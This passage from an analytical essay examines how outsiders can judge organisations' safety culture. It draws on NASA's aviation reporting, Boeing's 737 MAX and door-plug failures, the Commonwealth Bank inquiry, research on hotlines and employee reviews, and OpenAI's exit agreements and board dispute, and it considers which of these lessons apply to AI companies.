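This rule puts the principle of "just culture" into terms that a pilot can look up beforehand. Filing a report does not protect someone who breaks a regulation deliberately. A careless pilot cannot rely on the waiver repeatedly, because a finding of violation counts against them for five years even if the FAA waived the penalty. The waiver covers only the FAA's penalties, so it does not stop an employer from disciplining the pilot.

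NASA has no power to correct the hazards it hears about, but other organisations often respond to its alerts. In 2023 it issued an alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles International Airport. The airport replied that the area met standards, so an inspector checking against them would have passed the markings. The airport still promised to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake the pavement for a working taxiway.

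### What the number of reports can show

NASA's confidential reporting program received about 400 reports a month in its early days. It received 106,087 in 2023, or 8,841 a month, and averaged about 11,000 a month in the first half of 2025, according to the *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a safety foundation for charter airlines.

Nobody can calculate an accident rate from these figures because they depend partly on people's willingness to report, as with firms A and B, and on how much flying there is. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, but this did not mean that each flight had become safer. Several people may also report the same event. Some reports reach NASA through company programmes, so the total can grow when more companies take part.

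The charter foundation's members filed 210 reports in January 2025 and 146 in June. The foundation suggested that better safety and the end of winter weather could explain the drop, but conceded that fewer people might be taking part.

The public database is even more selective, because analysts choose which reports to examine fully and publish. In an undated and apparently old article, InvestigateWest quoted the system's director as saying that only 20% were chosen, because funding had been flat since 1997 while reports multiplied. The immunity also gives people who fear a penalty an extra reason to file, so the reports probably over-represent incidents in which someone may have broken a rule.

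The reports can show that a hazard exists and how an incident developed, often in the words of the person who made the mistake. NASA had issued 7,436 alerts by the end of 2023, and some led to documented repairs. It is reasonable to think this prevented accidents, but nobody can say how many, because there is no comparable aviation system without such reporting.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA delegates much of the work of certifying aircraft to employees of the manufacturer, who act on the agency's behalf while the company pays them. Boeing has more than 1,000 of these employees. The role depends on their willingness to speak up, since they must sometimes tell their employer that a design does not comply.

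In March 2017 the FAA certified the 737 MAX, a new version of Boeing's best-selling jet. It had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose down and relied on a single sensor measuring the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

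The fullest account of what people inside Boeing knew is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and its conclusions about motives are harsh, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own documents. In June 2016, Boeing engineers asked whether pilots would struggle if MCAS activated repeatedly, and what would happen if the sensor was wrong. Colleagues largely dismissed these concerns or dealt with them inadequately. Immediately after the Lion Air crash, neither Boeing nor the FAA told pilots that MCAS existed.

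A whistleblower gave the committee the results of a survey Boeing ran in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. More than 520 of the Boeing employees who act for the FAA took part. Of those who responded, 39% believed they had experienced undue pressure, and 80% of that group had experienced it more than once. In comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their duties to the FAA and to Boeing.

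When members of Congress asked about the 39% who had felt undue pressure, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, replied that 97% of employees understood the process for reporting it. A company that published only the second figure would appear to have a healthy speak-up culture. To Boeing's credit, it did ask employees about pressure, and its chief engineer testified that the company retrained managers and that the FAA audited what it had done.

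Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, where Boeing assembles the 737, raised a different concern. In June and July 2018 he warned the head of the 737 programme about exhausted workers and falling quality, and recommended stopping the line. Boeing did not stop it, and he took early retirement in August. After the Lion Air crash he wrote to Muilenburg, and a company lawyer discussed his concerns with him. In February 2019, less than three weeks before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, he wrote to every member of the board. He said none of them replied.

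Outsiders had some warning of the trouble at Renton. In early September 2018 The Seattle Times reported that unfinished tasks at the factory had grown from about 26,600 to 31,000 in roughly a week. One worker described "total chaos". Managers had told staff that they could not pause production because of the effects on suppliers, airlines and the share price.

Someone who read this less than eight weeks before the first crash could fairly have concluded that Boeing was putting its schedule first, as the committee later did. But they could not have learned from the reports which part of the aircraft might fail. The committee found no evidence that the factory problems Pierson described contributed to either crash, and he had known nothing about the design of MCAS.

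### An expert panel with access to Boeing

After the crashes, Boeing made many changes that outsiders could see. In 2019 it created a board committee on safety and launched Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports. It added the post of chief aerospace safety officer in 2021. The board also gave itself the power to take back executives' bonuses after certain safety failures. In 2020 the FAA accepted Boeing's safety management system, the set of procedures by which an organisation finds and controls its risks.

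Congress wanted to know whether such changes worked, so in Section 103 of the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 it required a panel of experts to review Boeing's safety culture and its handling of the work that the FAA delegates. The panel worked for almost a year and published its report, FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, in February 2024. Members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by the company and two of its unions. They also held more than 250 interviews, each at least an hour long, with FAA staff and with Boeing employees from line workers to a board member.

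As a condition of this access, each member signed separate non-disclosure agreements with the FAA and Boeing. Boeing marked all its documents as proprietary, so the panel could not print their contents, and members could not use assistants to help with the search. Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. The public therefore has to take some of the panel's conclusions on trust. But these are mostly unflattering to Boeing, and its conditions are unlikely to have made them harsher.

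The panel made 27 findings and 53 recommendations. Its main finding on culture was a "disconnect" between senior management and the rest of the company. Senior managers described safety as a foundation of the business, while many employees could not explain the company's safety culture programme or its purpose. Employees at every level doubted that the new safety system would last. Boeing tracked how many people completed safety training but showed the panel no measure of whether they had learned anything. The panel also asked for figures on whether Boeing's reforms had helped the staff who act for the FAA, but Boeing did not supply any.

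Employees distrusted Speak Up's promise of anonymity and preferred to tell their managers. That may work well under a good manager, but the panel could not confirm that anyone recorded and resolved these concerns systematically. Employees who filed reports did not always learn the outcome. Managers who decided on employees' pay and promotion might also have to investigate safety reports from their own departments, which made some employees hesitate to report. NASA's system avoids this conflict because its analysts have no authority over the people who write to them.

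The panel credited Boeing with some reforms. The company had moved the staff who act for the FAA into a separate organisation, which reduced the opportunities for interference. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings. Some engineers had little contact with their new supervisors and still reported to their old ones, despite the change "on paper". An outsider could not have seen from Boeing's organisation chart that these engineers were still working under the old arrangement.

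Two of the panel's most useful pieces of evidence were already public. When the FAA asked companies in 2009 whether it should require safety management systems, Boeing replied that it expected only small benefits for itself. Boeing's 2023 notice to shareholders explained how it had calculated executives' bonuses for 2022, and the panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of the annual award. A shareholder could have compared that figure with the company's policy at the time, which called safety its top priority.

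The panel used mainly qualitative methods and did not produce a score that could be compared with other manufacturers' scores, whereas researchers did produce comparable scores for American nuclear plants. It recommended that Boeing regularly have outside professionals assess its culture. In September 2024 the FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, of which 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both (FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024)).

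### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed out of Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a piece of fuselage that fills an opening some airlines use for an extra exit. Eight people suffered minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, found that four bolts were already missing from the door plug when Boeing delivered the aircraft. According to its report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), workers at Boeing's Renton factory opened the plug so that others could repair rivets beside it. Boeing's rules required them to create a removal record, which would have prompted an inspection once the plug was back in place. Nobody created one, so nobody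 inspected the plug after workers closed it without the bolts. The employees experienced in this task were not on duty when colleagues opened and closed the plug, and none of them said they knew who had opened it.

The board found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give staff enough training, guidance and oversight to follow the parts-removal process, rather than one worker's mistake. Documented problems with following that process went back at least ten years. Boeing had made corrections, which the FAA accepted, but they had not worked. The FAA's records and audits were too poor for it to notice that the same problem kept returning. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, said that such an accident "only happens when there are multiple system failures", as OPB (2025) reported.

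The NTSB also found that Boeing's safety management system, which the FAA had accepted in 2020, was still under development when the company built this aircraft and had not identified the risk. An outsider could have learned from the FAA's acceptance that the system's design met the standard, but not whether people in the factory were using it.

The panel had been at work for ten months when the plug came off. Its findings became public seven weeks later, too late to serve as a warning.

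After the accident, the FAA increased oversight of the Renton factory and temporarily capped production at 38 aircraft a month. Boeing said it regretted the accident and was continuing to strengthen safety and quality (WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols*).

### Why Speak Up reports increased

Employees used Speak Up much more after the accident. Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024) puts the increase at more than 500% for January and February 2024 compared with the same months of 2023, and attributes it to the company's efforts to encourage reporting. The increase for all of 2024 was 220%, according to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025).

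Boeing presents the 220% increase in Speak Up reports as a sign of progress. More problems can hardly be the whole explanation for the increase. There were 3.2 times as many reports, so if staff had been no more willing to use Speak Up than before, the number of problems would have had to more than triple in a year. Nothing in the NTSB's findings suggests that it did. The problems with parts removal went back at least ten years, though they had only recently received attention.

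The increase doesn't prove that employees had come to trust the channel. It was already very large in the first two months of 2024, just as the panel was completing a report that described widespread doubts about Speak Up, and people seldom regain trust that quickly. The early surge more likely came from alarm about the accident and from managers urging everyone to report.

The two percentages also allow a rough estimate of reporting after February 2024. Suppose employees had filed 100 reports a month throughout 2023. An increase of 500% would mean 600 a month in January and February 2024, and an increase of 220% over the year would mean 3,840 reports in total. The remaining ten months would then average 264 each, so reporting would have fallen after the initial surge but remained at more than twice its 2023 level. However, if the first two months of 2023 were unusually quiet, the surge was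 smaller than it looks and may not have faded.

Some of the increase may have come from employees using Speak Up instead of going to their managers, where the panel had found most concerns went. If 10 in every 100 concerns went to Speak Up in 2023 and 32 did in 2024, Speak Up reports would rise by 220% without staff raising more concerns overall. That shift would still be an improvement, because Boeing could count and track the concerns submitted through the portal.

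The best interpretation is that more employees knew about Speak Up and were willing to try it. To show whether they trusted it, Boeing could publish what share of the people who filed reports gave their names and what share were told the outcome. It could also repeat the 2016 survey and publish the new figure beside the old 39%. Employees who tried the portal in 2024 and heard nothing back may be less likely to use it again.

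### How the evidence became public

Most of the evidence about Boeing's culture existed for years before the public could read it.

| Evidence | When it existed | When it became public | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble with the parts-removal process | At least ten years before the 2024 accident | After the accident | NTSB investigation |
| Engineers' doubts about MCAS | June 2016 | After the crashes | Records that Congress obtained |
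| Survey on undue pressure | November 2016 | October 2019 | A whistleblower, through Congress |
| Pierson's warnings | June and July 2018 | December 2019 | His testimony to Congress |
| Disorder at the Renton factory | August and September 2018 | September 2018 | Workers who spoke to reporters |
| Distrust of Speak Up | By early 2024 | February 2024 | Expert panel required by law |

Only the disorder at Renton became public before the accident that prompted scrutiny of it, and it did so because workers talked to the press. Obtaining the technical evidence required official powers. The House committee collected about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others, and the NTSB could reconstruct how Boeing had built one particular aircraft. But investigators who can demand documents still have to know or guess that a document exists, and the committee learned of the undue-pressure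 survey from a whistleblower.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's safety management system would succeed only with accurate and continuing data about the company's safety culture. In June 2025 it recommended that an independent panel comprehensively review that culture, CBS News reported. A panel required by Congress had published its own review 16 months earlier. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said that Kelly Ortberg, who had become Boeing's chief executive the previous summer, had made many safety improvements but that more remained to be done.

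## Banks and listed companies: which outside data predict misconduct

Bank supervisors took up risk culture after the 2008 financial crisis, much as nuclear regulators had after Chernobyl. Unlike researchers who study reactors, those who study banks and other large companies can draw on public records of profits, fines and lawsuits from hundreds of listed companies. They can use these records to test whether information available outside a company is correlated with problems inside it.

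### The Financial Stability Board's four indicators

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. In April 2014 it published guidance to help supervisors assess risk culture, particularly at institutions whose failure could endanger the whole financial system. FSB (2014) called weak risk culture a root cause of the crisis and wanted supervisors to intervene before bad habits took hold. The guidance has four indicators, which Regulation Tomorrow (2014) lists by name. In plain terms they ask:

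- **Tone from the top:** do the board and senior managers act on the values they announce?
- **Accountability:** do staff know which risks are theirs, and does anything happen when they handle them badly?
- **Effective communication and challenge:** can people question a decision, and does bad news reach those who decide?
- **Incentives:** do pay and promotion reward careful handling of risk, or only financial results?

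The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar list. The four indicators help a supervisor decide where to look, but they don't produce a score. A supervisor with board minutes and the right to interview staff can investigate all four, while the public can usually see only what leaders say and some details of their pay. An Australian regulator used this kind of supervisory access to investigate one bank and published nearly everything it learned.

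### The inquiry into Commonwealth Bank

In 2017 AUSTRAC, Australia's anti-money-laundering agency, sued Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest financial institution. The bank faced allegations that it had broken laws against money laundering and terrorist financing almost 54,000 times, according to The New Daily's *Comm Bank ordered to put an extra $1 billion aside* (2018). On 28 August 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, announced an inquiry into the bank's governance, culture and accountability.

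The lawsuit followed several other scandals. The bank had mis-sold loans for investing in financial products, charged customers for financial advice they never received, and sold insurance that used an outdated definition of a heart attack. Each had already attracted much public scrutiny. Laker, Broadbent and Samuel (2018), in *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia*, argued that together the incidents pointed to a wider weakness, and an outsider could have drawn the same conclusion from press reports.

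The three panel members had a little over six months. Their team, from APRA and the consultancy Oliver Wyman, held more than 90 interviews, read over 10,000 documents and ran eleven focus groups with about 110 randomly chosen managers. Nearly 10,000 staff in the top layers of the bank received a 61-question online survey, and about 6,000 replied. The team also analysed the themes of the chief executive's weekly emails to staff.

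The panel had far broader evidence than any outsider could assemble, but that evidence had limits. The panel knew about the scandals before it started, which makes it easier to find a culture that explains them. It surveyed no other bank, so its figures can't show how unusual Commonwealth Bank was. Panel member John Laker had chaired APRA until 2014, and his term overlapped with the five years before the inquiry, on which the panel concentrated. The terms of reference did not cover APRA's supervision of the bank.

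### Staff reported problems, but managers were slow to fix them

In 2014 the bank started a campaign called SpeakUP to encourage staff to raise problems, and it seems to have worked. Focus group members said they felt safe speaking up, and the number of issues that staff and auditors identified rose by 24% during 2016. Internal auditors attributed the rise mainly to business staff logging more issues. But interviewees told the panel that many of the new issues were symptoms of the same few underlying problems.

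The bank was worst at resolving problems after they were found. Over three years, the average time to resolve the most serious issues rose from 200 to 275 days. By October 2017, the bank had extended the deadline at least twice for more than a quarter of the serious audit issues still open in areas where auditors had rated the controls, or management's response, unsatisfactory. In December 2014, auditors also checked five weaknesses in the bank's controls against money laundering, the subject of the 2017 lawsuit, and found that staff had closed four without fully dealing with the risk.

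The number of issues open at any time equals the number logged per day multiplied by the days each stays open, so more reporting and slower repair compound each other. Suppose staff log 100 serious issues a year and each takes 200 days to fix. About 55 will be open on a typical day (100 × 200 ÷ 365). If each takes 275 days, about 75 will be open, and if staff also log 24% more issues, about 93 will be. A speak-up campaign without more people to fix issues therefore produces a longer list, and staff at the bank told the panel that the volume of issues was "overwhelming".

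Few of these issues reached the people who could have got them resolved faster. The executive committee received reports of incidents that cost the bank more than A$1 million, a threshold that executives told the panel was too high. Weaknesses that had not yet caused a loss went to managers in their own business unit, and the committee did not receive reports on them from each unit. Board members paid little attention to long-outstanding issues until December 2015, when APRA criticised the bank for failing to identify, escalate and address significant operational risks. The bank accepted APRA's specific examples but rejected its general conclusion, which the panel later largely confirmed.

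Commonwealth Bank had made progress in getting staff to feel safe speaking up, but much less in giving them reason to expect action. Staff described risk issues that stayed unresolved, and the panel wrote of "learned helplessness". The sense of safety also depended on rank. In the survey, 95% of executive general managers agreed that people who reported misconduct through a confidential channel could be confident of protection, but only 68% of middle managers did. The panel checked some whistleblower cases and found that the bank had followed its policy in all of them, so part of the problem was that middle managers did not know this or did not believe it.

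The bank had also adopted a distorted version of just culture. Nearly 80% of the senior leaders interviewed mentioned good intent, and one person said that "if everyone has good intent, you won't get punished". Pilots who report to NASA escape a penalty only under strict conditions. At the bank, people too often accepted good intent as an excuse for a poor result without asking whether the person or the system had been capable of doing the job.

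### How good results hid the problem

Laker and colleagues concluded that continued financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank. Australia had gone 27 years without a recession, and the bank ranked first on many financial measures. Operational failures had damaged its reputation but had not caused large losses. Managers took this record as evidence that the bank was well run and cautious by nature. The panel called the result "chronic ease", the opposite of the "chronic unease" it admired in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

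The same results misled outsiders. Much of the public information was favourable, and some of it was accurate but incomplete.

| What outsiders could see | What the panel found inside |
|---|---|
| Highest customer satisfaction of the four big banks for five years | The board received satisfaction scores but no reports on complaints |
| "Integrity" and "accountability" among the bank's five official values | Relatively few staff agreed that senior leaders meant what they said |
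| A public whistleblower policy that met the industry's principles | About a third of middle managers did not say they felt protected |
| A strong financial record | Finance carried more weight than risk in decisions about investment |
| A series of scandals in different parts of the bank | Slow repair and little sharing of lessons between business units |

Only the scandals accurately reflected conditions inside the bank. The satisfaction scores were real, but an average over millions of customers can stay high while a small number suffer badly. Complaints would have revealed more, but although the bank recorded them thoroughly, it did little to look for patterns.

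The bank's own measurements were also too positive. Internal auditors consistently reported high awareness of risk, and over 90% of staff told the panel that their responsibilities for risk were clear. Similarly, almost everyone in the American nuclear survey agreed that raising concerns was their own responsibility. But many staff also told the panel that colleagues became defensive if challenged. The answers to this question differed more sharply from the bank's own survey than the answers to any other. The panel didn't establish why, but staff may well have been franker with an outside inquiry than with their employer.

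### The capital penalty

On 1 May 2018, APRA published the panel's report and accepted an enforceable undertaking, a set of legally binding promises, from the bank (APRA, 2018). It also added A$1 billion, then about US$753 million, to the capital the bank had to hold, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank's Success `Dulled Senses,' APRA Inquiry Finds* (2018). Unlike a fine, this left the money with the bank, but the bank could no longer use it to support more lending or return it to shareholders. The requirement lasted as long as the regulator was dissatisfied, which gave the bank a reason to finish its repairs.

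APRA reduced the extra requirement in November 2020. The consultancy Promontory checked the bank's progress in thirteen reports, which the bank published. Commonwealth Bank (2021) announced in October 2021 that it had completed its plan, and its chief executive, Matt Comyn, said the bank now had to show that the changes would last. Outsiders could follow the work for three years, although it is easier to verify that a bank has completed a plan than that its people behave differently.

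### Senior managers have a rosier view

The gap between ranks at Commonwealth Bank fits a wider pattern. For *Empirical Analysis of Risk Culture in Financial Institutions*, Sheedy and Griffin (2014) surveyed staff at two large Australian banks and one large North American bank, and received 10,730 responses from 113 business units. Staff replied anonymously and directly to the university. The questions covered whether the bank valued risk management, whether people ignored or excused problems (which the researchers called avoidance), whether they dealt with risks early, and whether their immediate manager set a good example.

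Senior staff viewed the culture significantly more favourably than junior staff did. Sheedy and Griffin think the most likely reason is that people hide bad news from their superiors. Senior staff may also have better managers, or be reluctant to criticise a culture they helped to create. In *Risk governance, structures, culture, and behavior* (2018), a later study of seven Australian and Canadian banks, Sheedy and Griffin again found that senior leaders had a "rosier perception" and were typically unaware of how much staff thought colleagues ignored problems. They advised leaders to rely on independent, anonymous surveys instead of their own impressions.

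Culture also varied far more within each bank than between banks. On a six-point scale, average avoidance scores in the 2014 study ranged from 2.67 at the best of the three banks to 2.97 at the worst. Given the reported spread of answers, a randomly chosen employee from the worst bank would report more avoidance than one from the best about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the banks were identical. But the share of favourable scores in individual business units ranged from 28% to 90%, so a bank's average could hide a unit in serious trouble. This variation between units agrees with what Edmondson found in hospital wards.

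The seven banks in the 2018 study looked much alike from outside, because all of them had the structures considered best practice. Governance researchers often use such structures, for example a well-paid chief risk officer, as a stand-in for sound risk management. But Sheedy and Griffin found significant differences in culture inside the banks, which is strong evidence against judging culture by formal structure.

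Their evidence about behaviour is weaker. In the 2014 study, perceptions of culture and risk structures, together with personal traits, explained 42% of the variation in how often people admitted to bad habits such as bending the rules. But the same people described both the culture and the behaviour in a single survey, and the banks chose which units and employees to invite. At one bank, only 21% of those invited replied. These results don't show that banks with better scores later have fewer scandals.

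### What companies say about their values

Outsiders can't usually survey a company's staff, but they can read its website. In *The Value of Corporate Culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013) tested whether this is useful. In 2011 they collected the values advertised by every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American listed firms, and sorted them into nine groups. Of these companies, 85% had a web page about their culture. Innovation appeared in 80% of cases and integrity in 70%.

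The researchers then compared these claims with each company's profitability, stock market value relative to its assets, customer satisfaction, and how often shareholders or others brought class actions against it. They found no link between advertising integrity and profits, market value or lawsuits. Companies that advertised integrity did have higher customer satisfaction, possibly because the claims are aimed at customers. The researchers explain the other results by arguing that claiming a value is very easy, so most companies do it whether or not they hold that value. They kept this conclusion in the journal version, *The value of corporate culture* (2015).

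Surveys by the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks employers, measured integrity as employees saw it. They covered 679 companies and about 410,000 full-time employees between 2007 and 2011. Employees rated two statements, "Management's actions match its words" and "Management is honest and ethical in its business practices". This time the ratings correlated with performance. When perceived integrity was one standard deviation higher, market value relative to assets was 0.19 standard deviations higher and profitability was 0.09 higher. These effects are small, since a company that moved from the middle of the integrity ranking to the top sixth would be expected to move from the middle of the market-value ranking to only about the 58th percentile.

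Happy employees may rate everything highly, including their managers' honesty, which researchers call a halo effect. Guiso and colleagues tried to remove it by controlling for employees' ratings of statements that have little to do with integrity, such as "This is a physically safe place to work", and the link between perceived integrity and profit remained. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that integrity raises profit, since profitable companies can more easily afford to keep their promises. The companies had also applied to be on a list of best employers, so the sample probably included few badly run ones. Profit is also a poor measure of good conduct, as the Commonwealth Bank case shows. The study is better evidence that advertised values are uninformative than that perceived integrity prevents misconduct.

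### Reports to company hotlines

Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied outcomes closer to misconduct. They obtained more than a million reports from NAVEX Global, a firm that runs confidential hotlines for other companies, and compared the listed American companies among its clients. Companies whose staff made more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller penalties.

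Edmondson suspected the same pattern in hospitals, but this sample is much larger and the outcome was not reported by the employees themselves. Allegations to the American nuclear regulator had the opposite meaning, but those are made outside the company.

The main weakness is that nobody assigned hotline use at random. A company whose managers encourage reports probably does other things well too, and those may explain why it is sued less. At Commonwealth Bank, however, staff logged more problems in the years when the bank took longer to fix them. The result is an average over many companies, so it doesn't show whether a rise at any one company, such as Boeing's 220% increase in Speak Up reports, is good news. Outsiders also rarely have the data. The researchers needed a hotline provider's cooperation and studied only its clients.

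### Employee reviews

Anyone can read the anonymous reviews that current and former employees post about their employers on Glassdoor. Ji, Rozenbaum and Welch (2017), in *Corporate Culture and Financial Reporting Risk*, found that companies with lower ratings for culture and values were later more likely to face enforcement by the US securities regulator and shareholder class actions over accusations of misleading investors. Campbell and Shang (2022), in *Tone at the Bottom*, identified language in the reviews that was associated with recorded violations of the law. This language helped to predict violations in data they had not used to build the measure.

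People choose whether to post reviews, so those who have just left angry may be over-represented. A company can also ask satisfied staff to post. These biases matter more for a single firm with a few dozen reviews than across thousands of firms, where they partly cancel out.

When an event is rare, a warning can flag more false cases than true ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 companies will commit a serious violation, and that a warning based on reviews catches 30 of them but wrongly flags one in five of the rest. It would flag 220 companies, of which 190 are innocent. A regulator could sensibly use that list to decide where to inspect first, but a journalist who treated being on it as proof of misconduct would be wrong about 86% of the time.

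### Unobtrusive indicators

Tom Reader and Alex Gillespie, psychologists at the London School of Economics, have developed a more general approach that uses "unobtrusive indicators of culture". These are measures taken from material that people produced for some other purpose, such as annual reports, executives' answers to analysts, online reviews or customer complaints. Employees don't fill in a questionnaire, so they can't adjust their answers to please their employer. *Unobtrusive indicators of culture for organizations* (Reader, Gillespie and colleagues, 2020) reviewed earlier uses of such data. *Stakeholders in Safety* (Reader and Gillespie, 2021) reported that patients' accounts of unsafe behaviour by hospital staff helped to distinguish hospitals with higher death rates.

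The inquiry into Commonwealth Bank used the method on a small scale. In emails in 2017, the chief executive mentioned customer satisfaction scores every month but rarely discussed risk management. The emails were evidence of the tone from the top that no manager had prepared for an assessor, and they matched what staff said in interviews.

Such indicators need interpretation, though, because an executive who seldom mentions safety may be indifferent to it or may leave the subject to a capable colleague. The indicators may also stop working once companies know that outsiders track them, since a communications department can put the word "safety" in every speech. Complaints from patients and customers are harder for companies to control, so they will probably stay useful for longer.

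### What could carry over to AI companies

The finding about advertised values should apply to AI companies with little change. It rests on how easy such claims are to make, and an AI developer can write "safety" on its website as easily as a bank could write "integrity". Good financial results shouldn't reassure anyone either. Commonwealth Bank was profitable for years despite serious weaknesses, and an AI company with similar weaknesses could still grow its revenue rapidly.

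Senior and junior staff at AI companies probably also see the culture differently, since they did at banks on two continents and experts found a similar disconnect at Boeing. Outsiders should therefore give little weight to a chief executive's description of the culture, even if it is sincere. A company that surveys its staff could have an independent body collect the answers. The company could then publish the results by rank and by team, because an overall average would hide the differences between ranks and between teams.

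The most useful measure from Commonwealth Bank is how long problems stay open. An AI company could report how many serious safety concerns its staff raised, how long they typically took to resolve, and how often managers extended a deadline. An auditor could reopen a sample of closed cases, as the bank's auditors did. Without that check, the figures would be unreliable, because a company could improve them by closing cases early.

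The statistical findings are harder to use. Hotline reports and employee reviews predict trouble across hundreds or thousands of companies, but only a handful develop frontier AI. With seven companies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.19, the size Guiso and colleagues found for market value, researchers would need roughly 215 companies, however carefully they measured each one.

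Researchers would also lack the outcomes. Fines and class actions take years to accumulate and mostly concern money, so they would be a poor measure of whether a company had tested a dangerous model properly. A private company has no daily share price, so its shareholders can't bring the usual suits over a fall in it. Listed companies such as Google and Meta have these records, but the records cover the whole business. Researchers can learn very little about the few hundred people who build and test AI models from thousands of reviews by people who sell advertising. An employee on a safety team of 20 also has good reason not to post a candid review, because they may be easy to identify.

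## OpenAI: the exit agreements and what they hid

Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. They also had to keep the promise secret. These terms restricted people who ought to be good witnesses to the company's risk culture, because they know it from the inside and no longer depend on its managers for pay or promotion. The terms became public six months after OpenAI's board accused its chief executive of not being candid.

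### Altman's removal and return

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, and in 2023 the non-profit's board still governed the business. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had removed Sam Altman as chief executive because he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no examples. Much of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned in less than a week.

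The vast majority of employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return, but the number of signatures is poor evidence of how far they trusted him. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he sat on the board that removed Altman. He had written the board a memo that year accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He later testified that he signed the letter to keep the company from being destroyed (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Employees with equity also had reason to want OpenAI to survive.

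Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, then oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale, according to an update from OpenAI (2023). The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that they had the power to dismiss him but did so hurriedly, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors' complaints may still have been true, because a board can have good grounds to dismiss someone without being obliged to. The summary doesn't describe the incidents that led the directors to lose trust in Altman.

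OpenAI did not release a full report, so outsiders had only the conclusions. According to a magazine investigation quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, many current and former employees were shocked at how little the company disclosed. Altman said he believed that all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings, but an unnamed person with direct knowledge called that a lie. At Commonwealth Bank, the regulator published the inquiry's report, so outsiders could compare its conclusions with much of the evidence.

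In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, supplied some of the missing detail. She said the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

### What sworn testimony added

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, sued in 2024, accusing OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. Altman's former colleagues testified about him at the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026.

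The trial produced no finding about Altman's honesty. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) reports that on 18 May the jury took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims as untimely, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Witnesses' claims about Altman therefore remain allegations, although they were made under penalty of perjury and documents from the time support some of them.

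The earliest of these documents is a memo from September 2022. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, wrote it for Altman alone, according to CNA's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars*. She told him that "constant panic" about projects, people and goals was causing chaos, and that the company talked about focus but tried to do everything fast. She wrote this more than a year before the board removed Altman, so the dispute over his job can't have influenced it. She complained of haste and disorder in the memo, but didn't accuse him of lying.

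Murati said in a recorded deposition that Altman had once told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviews models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). This is one person's account of one conversation, but if it is accurate, the chief executive tried to get around the company's own safety process.

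TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the deployment of GPT-4 in India was one of the red flags that led the board to act. That is hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's finding on product safety, unless what Altman had told the directors about the deployment troubled them more than the deployment itself. Toner's testimony fits that explanation, since she described a pattern of behaviour "related to his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight".

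Altman rejected these descriptions of him. He called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", spoke of "misunderstandings", and said he had not been trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, and Taylor testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. OpenAI's lead lawyer accused Musk's side of "character assassination". OpenAI's lawyers got a former employee, Rosie Campbell, to agree that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

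Outsiders could see almost none of this in 2023. Murati's memo took about three years and eight months to become public, and it came out because a wealthy competitor went to court.

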